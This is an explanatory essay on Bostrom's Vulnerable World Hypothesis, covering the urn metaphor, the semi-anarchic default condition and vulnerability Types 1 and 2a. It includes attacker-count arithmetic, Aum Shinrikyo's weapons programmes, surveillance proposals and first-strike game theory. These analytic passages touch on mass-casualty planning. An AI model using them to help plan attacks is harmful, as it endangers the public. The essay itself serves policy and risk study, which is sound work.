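# Bostrom's Classification of Civilizational Vulnerabilities: Types 0, 1, 2a and 2b

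## What the classification sorts: dangerous inventions in a weakly governed world

A civilizational vulnerability is a way new technology could bring disaster on civilization as a whole under roughly today's political conditions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted these vulnerabilities into four types, according to who could do the damage and what would lead them to do it. One type requires only a few people bent on destruction. In another, an experiment goes wrong unexpectedly, without anyone intending harm.

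Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the argument on his website as a working paper in 2018. A forum post of the time, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, copied out the main definitions, and they match the later ones word for word, so the scheme did not change on its way into print. Bostrom presented it at the TED2019 conference, and the journal *Global Policy* carried the final version in November 2019. In February 2021 came a shorter retelling for general readers in the magazine *Aeon*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*

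### The urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as a hand pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, from moderately harmful inventions to mixed blessings. Nuclear weapons are gray. They are terrible, but a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard and expensive to make. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that always, or at least by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. A ball can't be put back in the urn, because even if a government bans an invention, the knowledge survives or somebody rediscovers it.

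The definition covers only a civilization's own inventions. Bostrom grants that the European technologies of ocean travel and conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that the superior tools of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, but in those cases the inventors survived. He knows of no civilization that has destroyed itself through its own inventions, though he mentions local cultures that may have come close, such as the Easter Islanders, who by one well-known account cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

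Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful in choosing what to invent. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove, and that the urn is too crude a model because it treats innovation as essentially random. Technologies depend on one another, and Ćirković thinks researchers could map those dependencies, much as strategy games lay out a "tech tree", to find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. A reply under the 2018 forum post objects that the urn picture is too fatalistic, because it seems to imply that people who keep drawing must eventually draw a black ball. The commenter would rather imagine that some white balls lighten those still in the urn, as a century of medical progress has made a human-caused pandemic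 less dangerous.

Bostrom's paper already answers part of this objection. He admits that the plain urn leaves no room for choosing between lines of research, and he suggests changes to it. The balls could have textures that hint at their color before anyone draws them. Elastic bands could join some of them, so that one invention pulls others out with it. The urn would be long and tubular, because some technologies have to come before others, and a crowd of scuffling prospectors would replace the single hand. With these changes, people can influence the order of invention. The classification also does not depend on the urn. It defines the four types by what a technology makes possible and what people would then do with it, whether the technology arrived by accident or by plan.

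### The hypothesis and the default condition

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In the exact version, Bostrom writes that if "technological development continues", people will "at some point" gain "a set of capabilities" with which civilizational devastation becomes "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

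The wording is looser than the urn picture because it refers to a set of capabilities, so the danger may come from several technologies that are each harmless alone. Bostrom also uses "technology" more broadly than usual, counting scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes as possible black balls, alongside machines. A new way of organizing criminals could qualify in principle. He accepts that stopping technological development in this sense would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity.

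The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features, and Bostrom takes today's world to have all of them.

*Limited capacity for preventive policing* means that states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Even well-run states fall short of this standard, since murders still happen there despite serious efforts to prevent them.

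*Limited capacity for global governance.* Countries have no reliable way to protect shared goods such as the atmosphere or to solve global coordination problems, in which every country would gain if all held back but each has its own reasons not to. Both tasks are hardest when countries believe their vital security interests are at stake.

*Diverse motivations.* The world has many actors, both people and states, with the usual range of human motives. Many want money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act "in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

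The term "anarchy" has an older use in the study of international relations, where it means that no authority stands above states. Bostrom's notion is a matter of degree, and it also includes the imperfect control that states have over the people inside their borders. This imperfect control matters little while one person can do only limited harm. If individuals gained far greater destructive power, the same small lapses in policing would lead to far more harm.

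Critics have found gaps in this definition. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that its first two features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks, and that terms like "governance" might mean little for beings very unlike humans. This is a minor problem if one's concern is Earth. Ćirković makes a more practical objection, and a good one. He argues that all three features concern what happens after a dangerous technology exists, and none concerns how societies choose what to research, although that process is at least as anarchic. A world that steered research away from the most dangerous technologies, but policed and governed itself no better than today's, would still be semi-anarchic on Bostrom's definition. It is unclear whether the hypothesis would apply to such a world, because "technological development continues" could be read to include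 or exclude development steered in this way.

Ćirković also argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes, like that of the richest one per cent, and he suspects that living under totalitarian rule is one of the things that pushes people into it. This is compatible with Bostrom's definition, which identifies people by what they would do, however they came to be that way.

### How much harm counts as devastation

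Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade.

Both figures lie well outside modern experience. If 15 per cent of the world's roughly eight billion people died, the toll would be 1.2 billion. Bostrom notes that this share of humanity is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. The largest recorded drop in world GDP, during the Great Depression, was an estimated 15 per cent or less, and GDP had mostly recovered within a few years.

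Even so, the threshold is far below human extinction. Bostrom is best known for his work on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and he does describe a version of the hypothesis with that higher bar. He sets it aside because of how he wants to use the idea. Leaving the default condition would take drastic steps, such as much heavier surveillance or something close to a world government, and people have reasonable objections to both. He wants to know how bad the alternative must be to outweigh those objections, and he thinks something well short of extinction would be enough. He supposes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept a large increase if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. People who value national sovereignty might likewise prefer a world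 government to a nuclear holocaust.

Setting the bar at devastation rather than existential catastrophe makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a world can be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if no technology in it could ever end the human species. The lower bar also weakens the claim, often made by writers on existential risk, that human technology threatens civilization more than natural hazards do. Bostrom finds this claim plausible but concedes that the case is less clear-cut for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

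### Opening, closing and stabilizing

Vulnerabilities have a beginning and sometimes an end. Suppose a scientist had discovered a way to make nuclear bombs from household materials. In Bostrom's terms, the vulnerability would begin with that discovery. It would end when affordable defenses could keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It could also end if civilization declined and lost the ability to make the bombs, though stockpiles made before the decline could prolong the danger. If no defense were possible and no such decline occurred, the world would stay vulnerable permanently.

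Permanent vulnerability need not end in catastrophe, because the world can, at least in theory, be stabilized. The dangerous capability remains, but the semi-anarchic default condition changes enough to keep anyone from causing the disaster. How much has to change depends on the vulnerability. Bostrom lists four possible routes to stabilization: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. The hypothesis predicts devastation only for a world that keeps inventing new technologies and leaves its political order much as it is.

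Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question" and says that arguing for it is not a main purpose of the paper. He adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) pointed out that readers could overlook this caution, because the paper appeared when many people in the technology world were already warning that small groups could do more and more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend.

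Nielsen thinks Bostrom was right to leave the matter open, and gives some reasons not to dismiss it quickly. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. His doubt was sensible for someone who didn't know nuclear physics. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each sealed in a thin layer of oxide. Fire would be unknown there, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight. The burning metal would be hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen to keep the fire going. The inhabitants would not suspect the danger until their chemistry was good enough to create it.

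The example shows that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but not how likely this is on Earth, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it does. He also proposes a rough converse of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the default condition persists. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. The position on that continuum matters a good deal for policy, because Bostrom holds that the case for stronger policing and global governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the world is vulnerable.

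### The four types

Bostrom introduces the types in the order 1, 2a, 2b, 0, and gives each a nickname from a thought experiment. Types 2a and 2b share a number because both depend on incentives that would influence ordinary actors, whereas Type-1 depends on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom and van der Merwe leave Type-0, the accidental kind, out of their retelling.

| Type | Who can do the damage | What motive is needed | Bostrom's example |
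|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups | Willingness to cause mass destruction even at high cost to oneself | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Ordinary motives, such as fear that a rival will attack first | "Safe first strike": a nuclear attack can destroy the enemy's means of retaliation |
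| Type-2b | A great many actors, each insignificant alone | Ordinary motives, such as money or convenience | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet several times as much |
| Type-0 | Whoever puts the new technology to use | No wish to do harm, only a mistaken belief that the benefits outweigh the costs | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the Earth |

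## Type-1: mass destruction within reach of small groups

Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that "the actions of actors in the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely", as long as the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Everyone else is protected at present because the people in this residual can't do much damage, and a Type-1 technology would remove that protection.

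### Easy nukes

Bostrom explains Type-1 with an alternative history that changes one fact of physics. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Building the bomb then took an enormous industrial effort. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard instead realizes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

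Szilard would try secrecy first, as he did in reality. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he gave no reason, few would listen. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics would bring the idea within reach of any inventive student.

A government ban on nuclear physics would do little better. The government would have to close university departments without saying why, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and some of those would tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who opposed the ban might publish on principle, as the American magazine *The Progressive* did with secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Its writer argued that secrecy itself kept the nuclear establishment in business. Even if nobody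 in the United States talked, scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves.

Banning the ingredients would also fail, because no civilization can do without metal. A government could outlaw glass, but broken panes would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Bostrom thinks the political will for such measures would appear only after several cities had been destroyed. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under paid informers and frequent police raids, and anyone who keeps forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

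Deterrence fails because it works only on people who care what happens to them, and some attackers would go ahead even if they were certain of being caught.

In one respect, the real world is closer to this scenario than most people would guess. Nielsen points out that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A one-kiloton explosion releases about four trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity, and he estimates that the American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design himself. Taylor's method still required plutonium. Nobody knows an easy way to make it, and governments control its distribution. Much of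 the world's safety from nuclear attack by small groups depends on the scarcity of such materials.

### Ease against destructiveness

Whether a technology is easy enough to use to count as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom compares two scenarios. In "very easy nukes", anyone can build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilization is clearly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. This scenario might not qualify because most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous.

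In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five people working for a year can again build a weapon, but this time it is a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. This scenario does qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one group anywhere has to succeed. He concludes that a Type-1 vulnerability exists when it is extremely easy to do a moderate amount of harm, or moderately easy to do an extreme amount. "Moderate" is relative here and includes the loss of a city.

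### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, a world population of 8.2 billion would include 8,200 such people. The threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.23 billion people. If each successful attack killed a million people, 1,230 successful attacks would reach that threshold.

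If *r* is the share of the world's population in the apocalyptic residual, *q* is the fraction of them who succeed, and *d* is the number of deaths per success, then the toll is at least 15 per cent of the population when *r* × *q* × *d* is at least 0.15. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the population. An easier technology raises *q* and a more destructive one raises *d*, so a technology that kills ten times as many people per success reaches the same toll with a tenth of the success rate.

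| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Share of 8,200 attackers who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 150 per cent, so one attack each is not enough |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 15 per cent |
| 10 million | 123 | 1.5 per cent |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16 per cent |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.02 per cent |

If each attack killed 100,000 people, there would be too few attackers to reach the death threshold, which fits Bostrom's hesitation over "moderately easy nukes". His economic threshold could still be reached with fewer attacks, since losing a few hundred large cities might well halve world output.

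In "easy nukes", the hundreds of attackers don't need to coordinate. One conspiracy would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them undetected to hundreds of cities, even if each bomb were simple to make. Separate attackers can produce the same result by each destroying the nearest city. Bostrom mentions ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen as possible motives. An extortionist who destroys one city may not want to bring down civilization, so the potential attackers include more than just people who want the world to end. Bostrom also expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

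In some scenarios, such as "bio-doom", one successful attack is enough to cause mass destruction. If *N* people have the means, and each independently has a probability *p* of making a successful attack, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, that chance is 0.1 per cent for a thousand capable people, 63 per cent for a million, and more than 99 per cent for five million. Spreading a capability from a few specialist laboratories to the educated public could therefore turn a remote risk into a near certainty, even if no one became more malicious.

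Bostrom says the conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers, and given *p* it does. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the residual, its size will rarely differ from 8,200 by more than 200. But he offers no measurement of *p*. If it were one in a billion, there would be about eight attackers, and at a million deaths each they would fall far short of devastation. Even at that rate, if one successful attack with a pathogen were enough, the chance of disaster would exceed 99.9 per cent, provided everyone in the residual could carry it out. The argument is therefore much stronger for a technology that can kill billions in one use than for one that destroys a city at a time.

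If one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction, a random group of five colleagues will almost never all be willing, so an attacker who needs a team has to recruit one. Ćirković suspects that even Type-1 attacks need some minimum number of people working together.

### People who tried

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a short history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and some had expertise in science and technology. At first, the cult's leaders only predicted an apocalypse. It would start in 1997 with a nuclear conflict between Japan and the United States and kill most of humanity, but spare the cult's members. After the leaders failed to win political power in 1990, they set out to cause the apocalypse themselves.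 They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, worked on missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, all without most members' knowledge.

The cult made several attacks with sarin, a nerve gas, and with other chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people and affecting thousands. The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote that the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. That figure presumably counts lethal doses, and the gap between it and the actual death toll gives a fair idea of how hard it is to deliver such a weapon. Aum had money, scientists and several years, but it came nowhere near the threshold of devastation.

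Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. These cases are good evidence that some organized groups are willing to kill on this scale, but much weaker evidence of how common such people are, because people who have the wish but not the means usually leave no record.

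### Changing people's motives

Bostrom expects little from government efforts to shrink the residual, such as better mental health care or programmes that draw people out of extremist movements. Where one attacker is enough to cause mass destruction, the residual would have to fall to zero. More generally, he estimates that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom explains the estimate in words, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need in order to cause devastation, he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Needing 10 to 100 attackers is then as probable as needing 100 to 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 of an order of magnitude. This prevents devastation in 0.30 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, of cases if the possibilities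 span three orders of magnitude, and in 5 per cent if they span six. Bostrom's own illustration ranges from a technology that lets an average person kill a million people to one that lets that person kill everyone. That range is about 3.9 orders of magnitude, which gives 8 per cent.

These are percentage points of probability. They match Bostrom's "per cent" only if devastation was already nearly certain, as the definition of a Type-1 vulnerability more or less requires. The effect can also be smaller. If all 8,200 attackers in the earlier example could succeed, halving their number would not prevent devastation. The remaining 4,100 would still be more than three times as many as needed, at a million deaths each.

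The calculation covers whether devastation happens but not when. If one success is enough and attempts come at random, halving the number of attackers roughly doubles the wait for the first success. Ćirković defends deradicalization as a way to gain time, and the extra years are valuable if somebody uses them to build defenses. Bostrom allows for something similar when a technology is new. For the first few years, only trained people in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use a dangerous biological technique, so closer screening of job applicants there could make a real difference.

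### Preventive policing

If secrecy, bans, deterrence and better motives all fall short, the remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom holds that stabilizing a Type-1 vulnerability would take an extremely well-developed capacity for preventive policing, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. How feasible this is depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. He thinks a state that fully used existing technology could already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. He also sees a role for global governance, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could expose all the others to attack.

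Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches it and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a police unit or a drone. People can take off the tag only in places that have their own sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

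Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not claim that anyone could build such a system at that price today. Monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion, which is under 1 per cent if world GDP is above $115 trillion, roughly its present size. Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement.

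How reliable the policing would have to be depends on how many people each attacker could kill. If the 8,200 people in the earlier calculation each tried to destroy a city of a million, police would have to stop just over 85 per cent of them to keep the toll below the formal threshold, and more than 1,200 cities might still be lost. If each tried to release a pathogen that could kill billions, police could let through only about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent. No police force has ever been that reliable, and a capable cult would study the system for weaknesses.

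False alarms are the other difficulty. A program that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would raise 8.2 million false alarms, a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom foresees that frightened states might lock people up on weak evidence, for instance whenever indicators suggested a chance above 1 per cent of a city-destroying attack. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. For 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. He also mentions milder measures, such as putting tags only on a list of people of "heightened concern", or keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment.

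Bostrom argues for acting early because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass murder. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off.

Bostrom acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". A despotic regime could use the system to protect itself from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life. People who thought that everything they said was on record might become guarded and bland. As a partial safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate and each official sees only the information that a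 particular decision requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by preventing a cruder project begun in a panic.

### Whether technology is moving this way

The case for such measures depends partly on whether Type-1 technologies are likely to appear. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that there is a trend toward small groups doing more damage, and cited two other observers in support. Kevin Kelly wrote in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, examined an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about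 equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A reader objected that cost per weapon is the wrong measure, since a thief doesn't pay for development.

This is the best evidence about the past in the debate, and it counts against the claim that small groups have grown steadily more destructive. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one bad discovery. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a 1930 chart of explosive yields. The drawback of this reasoning is that almost no historical evidence could then count against the hypothesis.

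Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable procedures that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. He answers the objection that anything so easy would already have happened by chance by arguing that random processes try out the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, whereas a person who understands the underlying science knows where to look. He adds that such recipes depend on circumstances as well as on physical law. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it.

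Nielsen used to take for granted that science does more good than harm and that governments should restrict only its plainly bad applications, a view close to the Friendly World Hypothesis, his rough converse of Bostrom's. He came to doubt that it can guide basic research forever, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts adopt it by default without arguing for it. By 2026 his position had hardened. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources, and he worries that advanced AI will speed up the discovery of worse things. These are judgments about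 what is possible, and he offers no data series of the kind Hanson asked for.

### Whether surveillance would be worse

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's case for stronger government. Bostrom looks for its overlooked benefits and spends almost no time on its drawbacks because, he says, people already know them. Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that someone should look just as hard for overlooked drawbacks. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and Hanson fears the same is true of extreme scenarios, because nobody knows how to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

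Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably raise existential risk. He would rather rely on technological antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered pandemic, and blast-resistant buildings or more scattered settlement could reduce the damage from easy nukes. If every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, he reasons, faster progress in all technologies makes it more likely that the antidote will be developed in time.

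Readers of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Tabarrok had made Bostrom sound like an advocate of measures he mostly analyzes. This is largely right. Bostrom says the danger gives a reason in favor of surveillance and declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against, although the misreading is understandable because his summary for policymakers states the need for worldwide monitoring without that caution. Others replied that a true black ball devastates civilization by default, so anyone who assumes that vaccines will cope is assuming that the technology is not a black ball. The most damaging objection was that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it, because an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defense may have to work everywhere and all the time.

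Tabarrok answered that an antidote counts only if it is cheap and powerful enough to beat the weapon when both appear together. That fixes the reasoning but makes it much less likely that every weapon has an antidote. His doubts about governments are harder to dismiss. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country still pays them. He argued that a state that could watch everyone might stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position.

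Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate humanity. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slides into totalitarianism, it could create a vicious circle by enlarging the group it is supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also weakens the point, because if halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 to 10 points, doubling it should raise the risk by about the same amount.

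The strength of the case against surveillance depends on the Type-1 technology. A disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity leaves 85 per cent to recover, whereas a worldwide regime that could detect every plot against itself might last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance could therefore do more harm than a technology that destroys cities. A pathogen that could kill everyone is also an existential danger, so the case against surveillance then depends on the probability of each catastrophe, which nobody has estimated with any confidence.

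Some writers hope to avoid the choice. Nielsen is extremely hesitant about the Panopticon but asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they hold, and notes that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and served the regime that built them. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a provably beneficial system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes up the same idea and suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards, so that no human sees the innocent material. It is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology alone, because the defenses would have to work against every kind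 of weapon of mass destruction.

Nielsen also compares the problem with fire. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, through measures such as building codes, better materials and alarms, rather than trying to make matches safe. Some researchers would like to secure buildings against disease in a similar way.

Narrower measures attract less opposition. Bostrom recommends that a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories and hobbyists don't need their own synthesis machines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also favors monitoring DNA synthesis to reduce some biological risks at small cost. Nielsen mentions encryption methods that could let a company screen an order without learning what the customer is working on. These measures work only if attackers need something that few suppliers sell, and in the "easy nukes" scenario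 they need only glass, metal and a battery.

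## Type-2a: powerful actors with reasons to cause mass harm

In a Type-2a vulnerability, as Bostrom defines it, technology has advanced so far that some powerful actors "have the ability to produce civilization-devastating harms" and have incentives to use it while the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. These actors are usually states, perhaps alongside a few especially powerful organizations of other kinds. Preventive policing does little against this danger because the danger comes from the governments that run the police.

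A Type-2a vulnerability, unlike a Type-1 vulnerability, can arise without destruction becoming any easier. Even if nuclear weapons stay so hard to build that only large, advanced states have them, a stronger incentive to use them could create the vulnerability. If only one leader in a million would order a nuclear first strike, there would be little danger in a handful of leaders being able to order one. The danger would be much greater if a new technology gave ordinary leaders a strong reason to strike first, such as fear that an enemy was about to do so.

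More people may be able to launch a state's nuclear weapons than the public supposes. Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, that for a significant part of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several ranks down the American chain of command. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Even a thousand officers with that authority would be very unlikely to include a member of the apocalyptic residual, so an incentive that appeals to normal people is the greater danger.

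### Safe first strike

Bostrom's main example alters a few facts about the nuclear arms race. Many strategists believe the race became less dangerous by the mid-1960s because both superpowers had acquired a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis.

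Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* became the classic statement of the view that changes in technology could easily upset the nuclear balance. Wohlstetter questioned the assumption, held by many eminent people in the late 1950s, that deterrence would follow automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. A missile that the enemy can destroy on the ground deters nobody, so a country's security depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack.

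Submarines did the most to preserve the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because an attacker had little hope of finding and sinking all of them at once. The United States also kept nuclear bombers continuously in the air for a time, but this was very expensive and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a force large enough to guarantee retaliation might also be large enough to disarm the enemy, who would then have a reason to strike first. Road-mobile missile launchers are harder to hit, and the Soviet Union added some stability by deploying them in 1985.

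Bostrom then imagines a world without these protections. Some technology makes missile submarines easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so a country under attack can't fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, and the other would be destroyed. Each side might attack for fear that the other would strike first, even if neither wanted war.

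"Relatively unscathed" understates the harm to the attacker. Radioactive fallout would reach its allies and to some extent its own territory, and the world economy would fall into a depression. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and cause a worldwide famine. War planners of the time largely ignored this effect, known as nuclear winter. But a first strike can still tempt leaders who wrongly believe it is safe.

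The real Cold War may have been closer to this scenario than most strategists thought. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom writes in a note that advances in sensing, drones and AI again threaten deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

### How fear turns into a reason to attack

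In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could lead two rational opponents to war. Each might fear an attack a little, then fear that the other side was also afraid, and so on, until a small initial danger had become a large one.

In a simple example of this mechanism, two states each choose whether to strike or wait. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, using invented numbers.

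| What happens | Vulnerable forces | Secure second strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| This state strikes alone | −10 | −95 |
| Only the other state strikes | −100 | −100 |
| Both strike | −55 | −100 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state will strike. With vulnerable forces, waiting has an expected value of −100*p*. Striking has an expected value of −10(1 − *p*) − 55*p*, which simplifies to −10 − 45*p*. Striking is therefore better when 55*p* > 10, or when *p* exceeds about 18 per cent. A government can therefore have reason to strike even if it thinks its rival will probably not attack.

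Schelling described how mutual fear can compound until a government decides to strike first. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is simply aggressive, which isn't enough to justify a strike. If it also sees a 10 per cent chance that a peaceful rival will strike out of fear, the total chance of attack is 10 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent, or 19 per cent. In this example, that makes striking the better choice. The rival can reason the same way, and if each side guesses that the other is doing so, the fear is justified.

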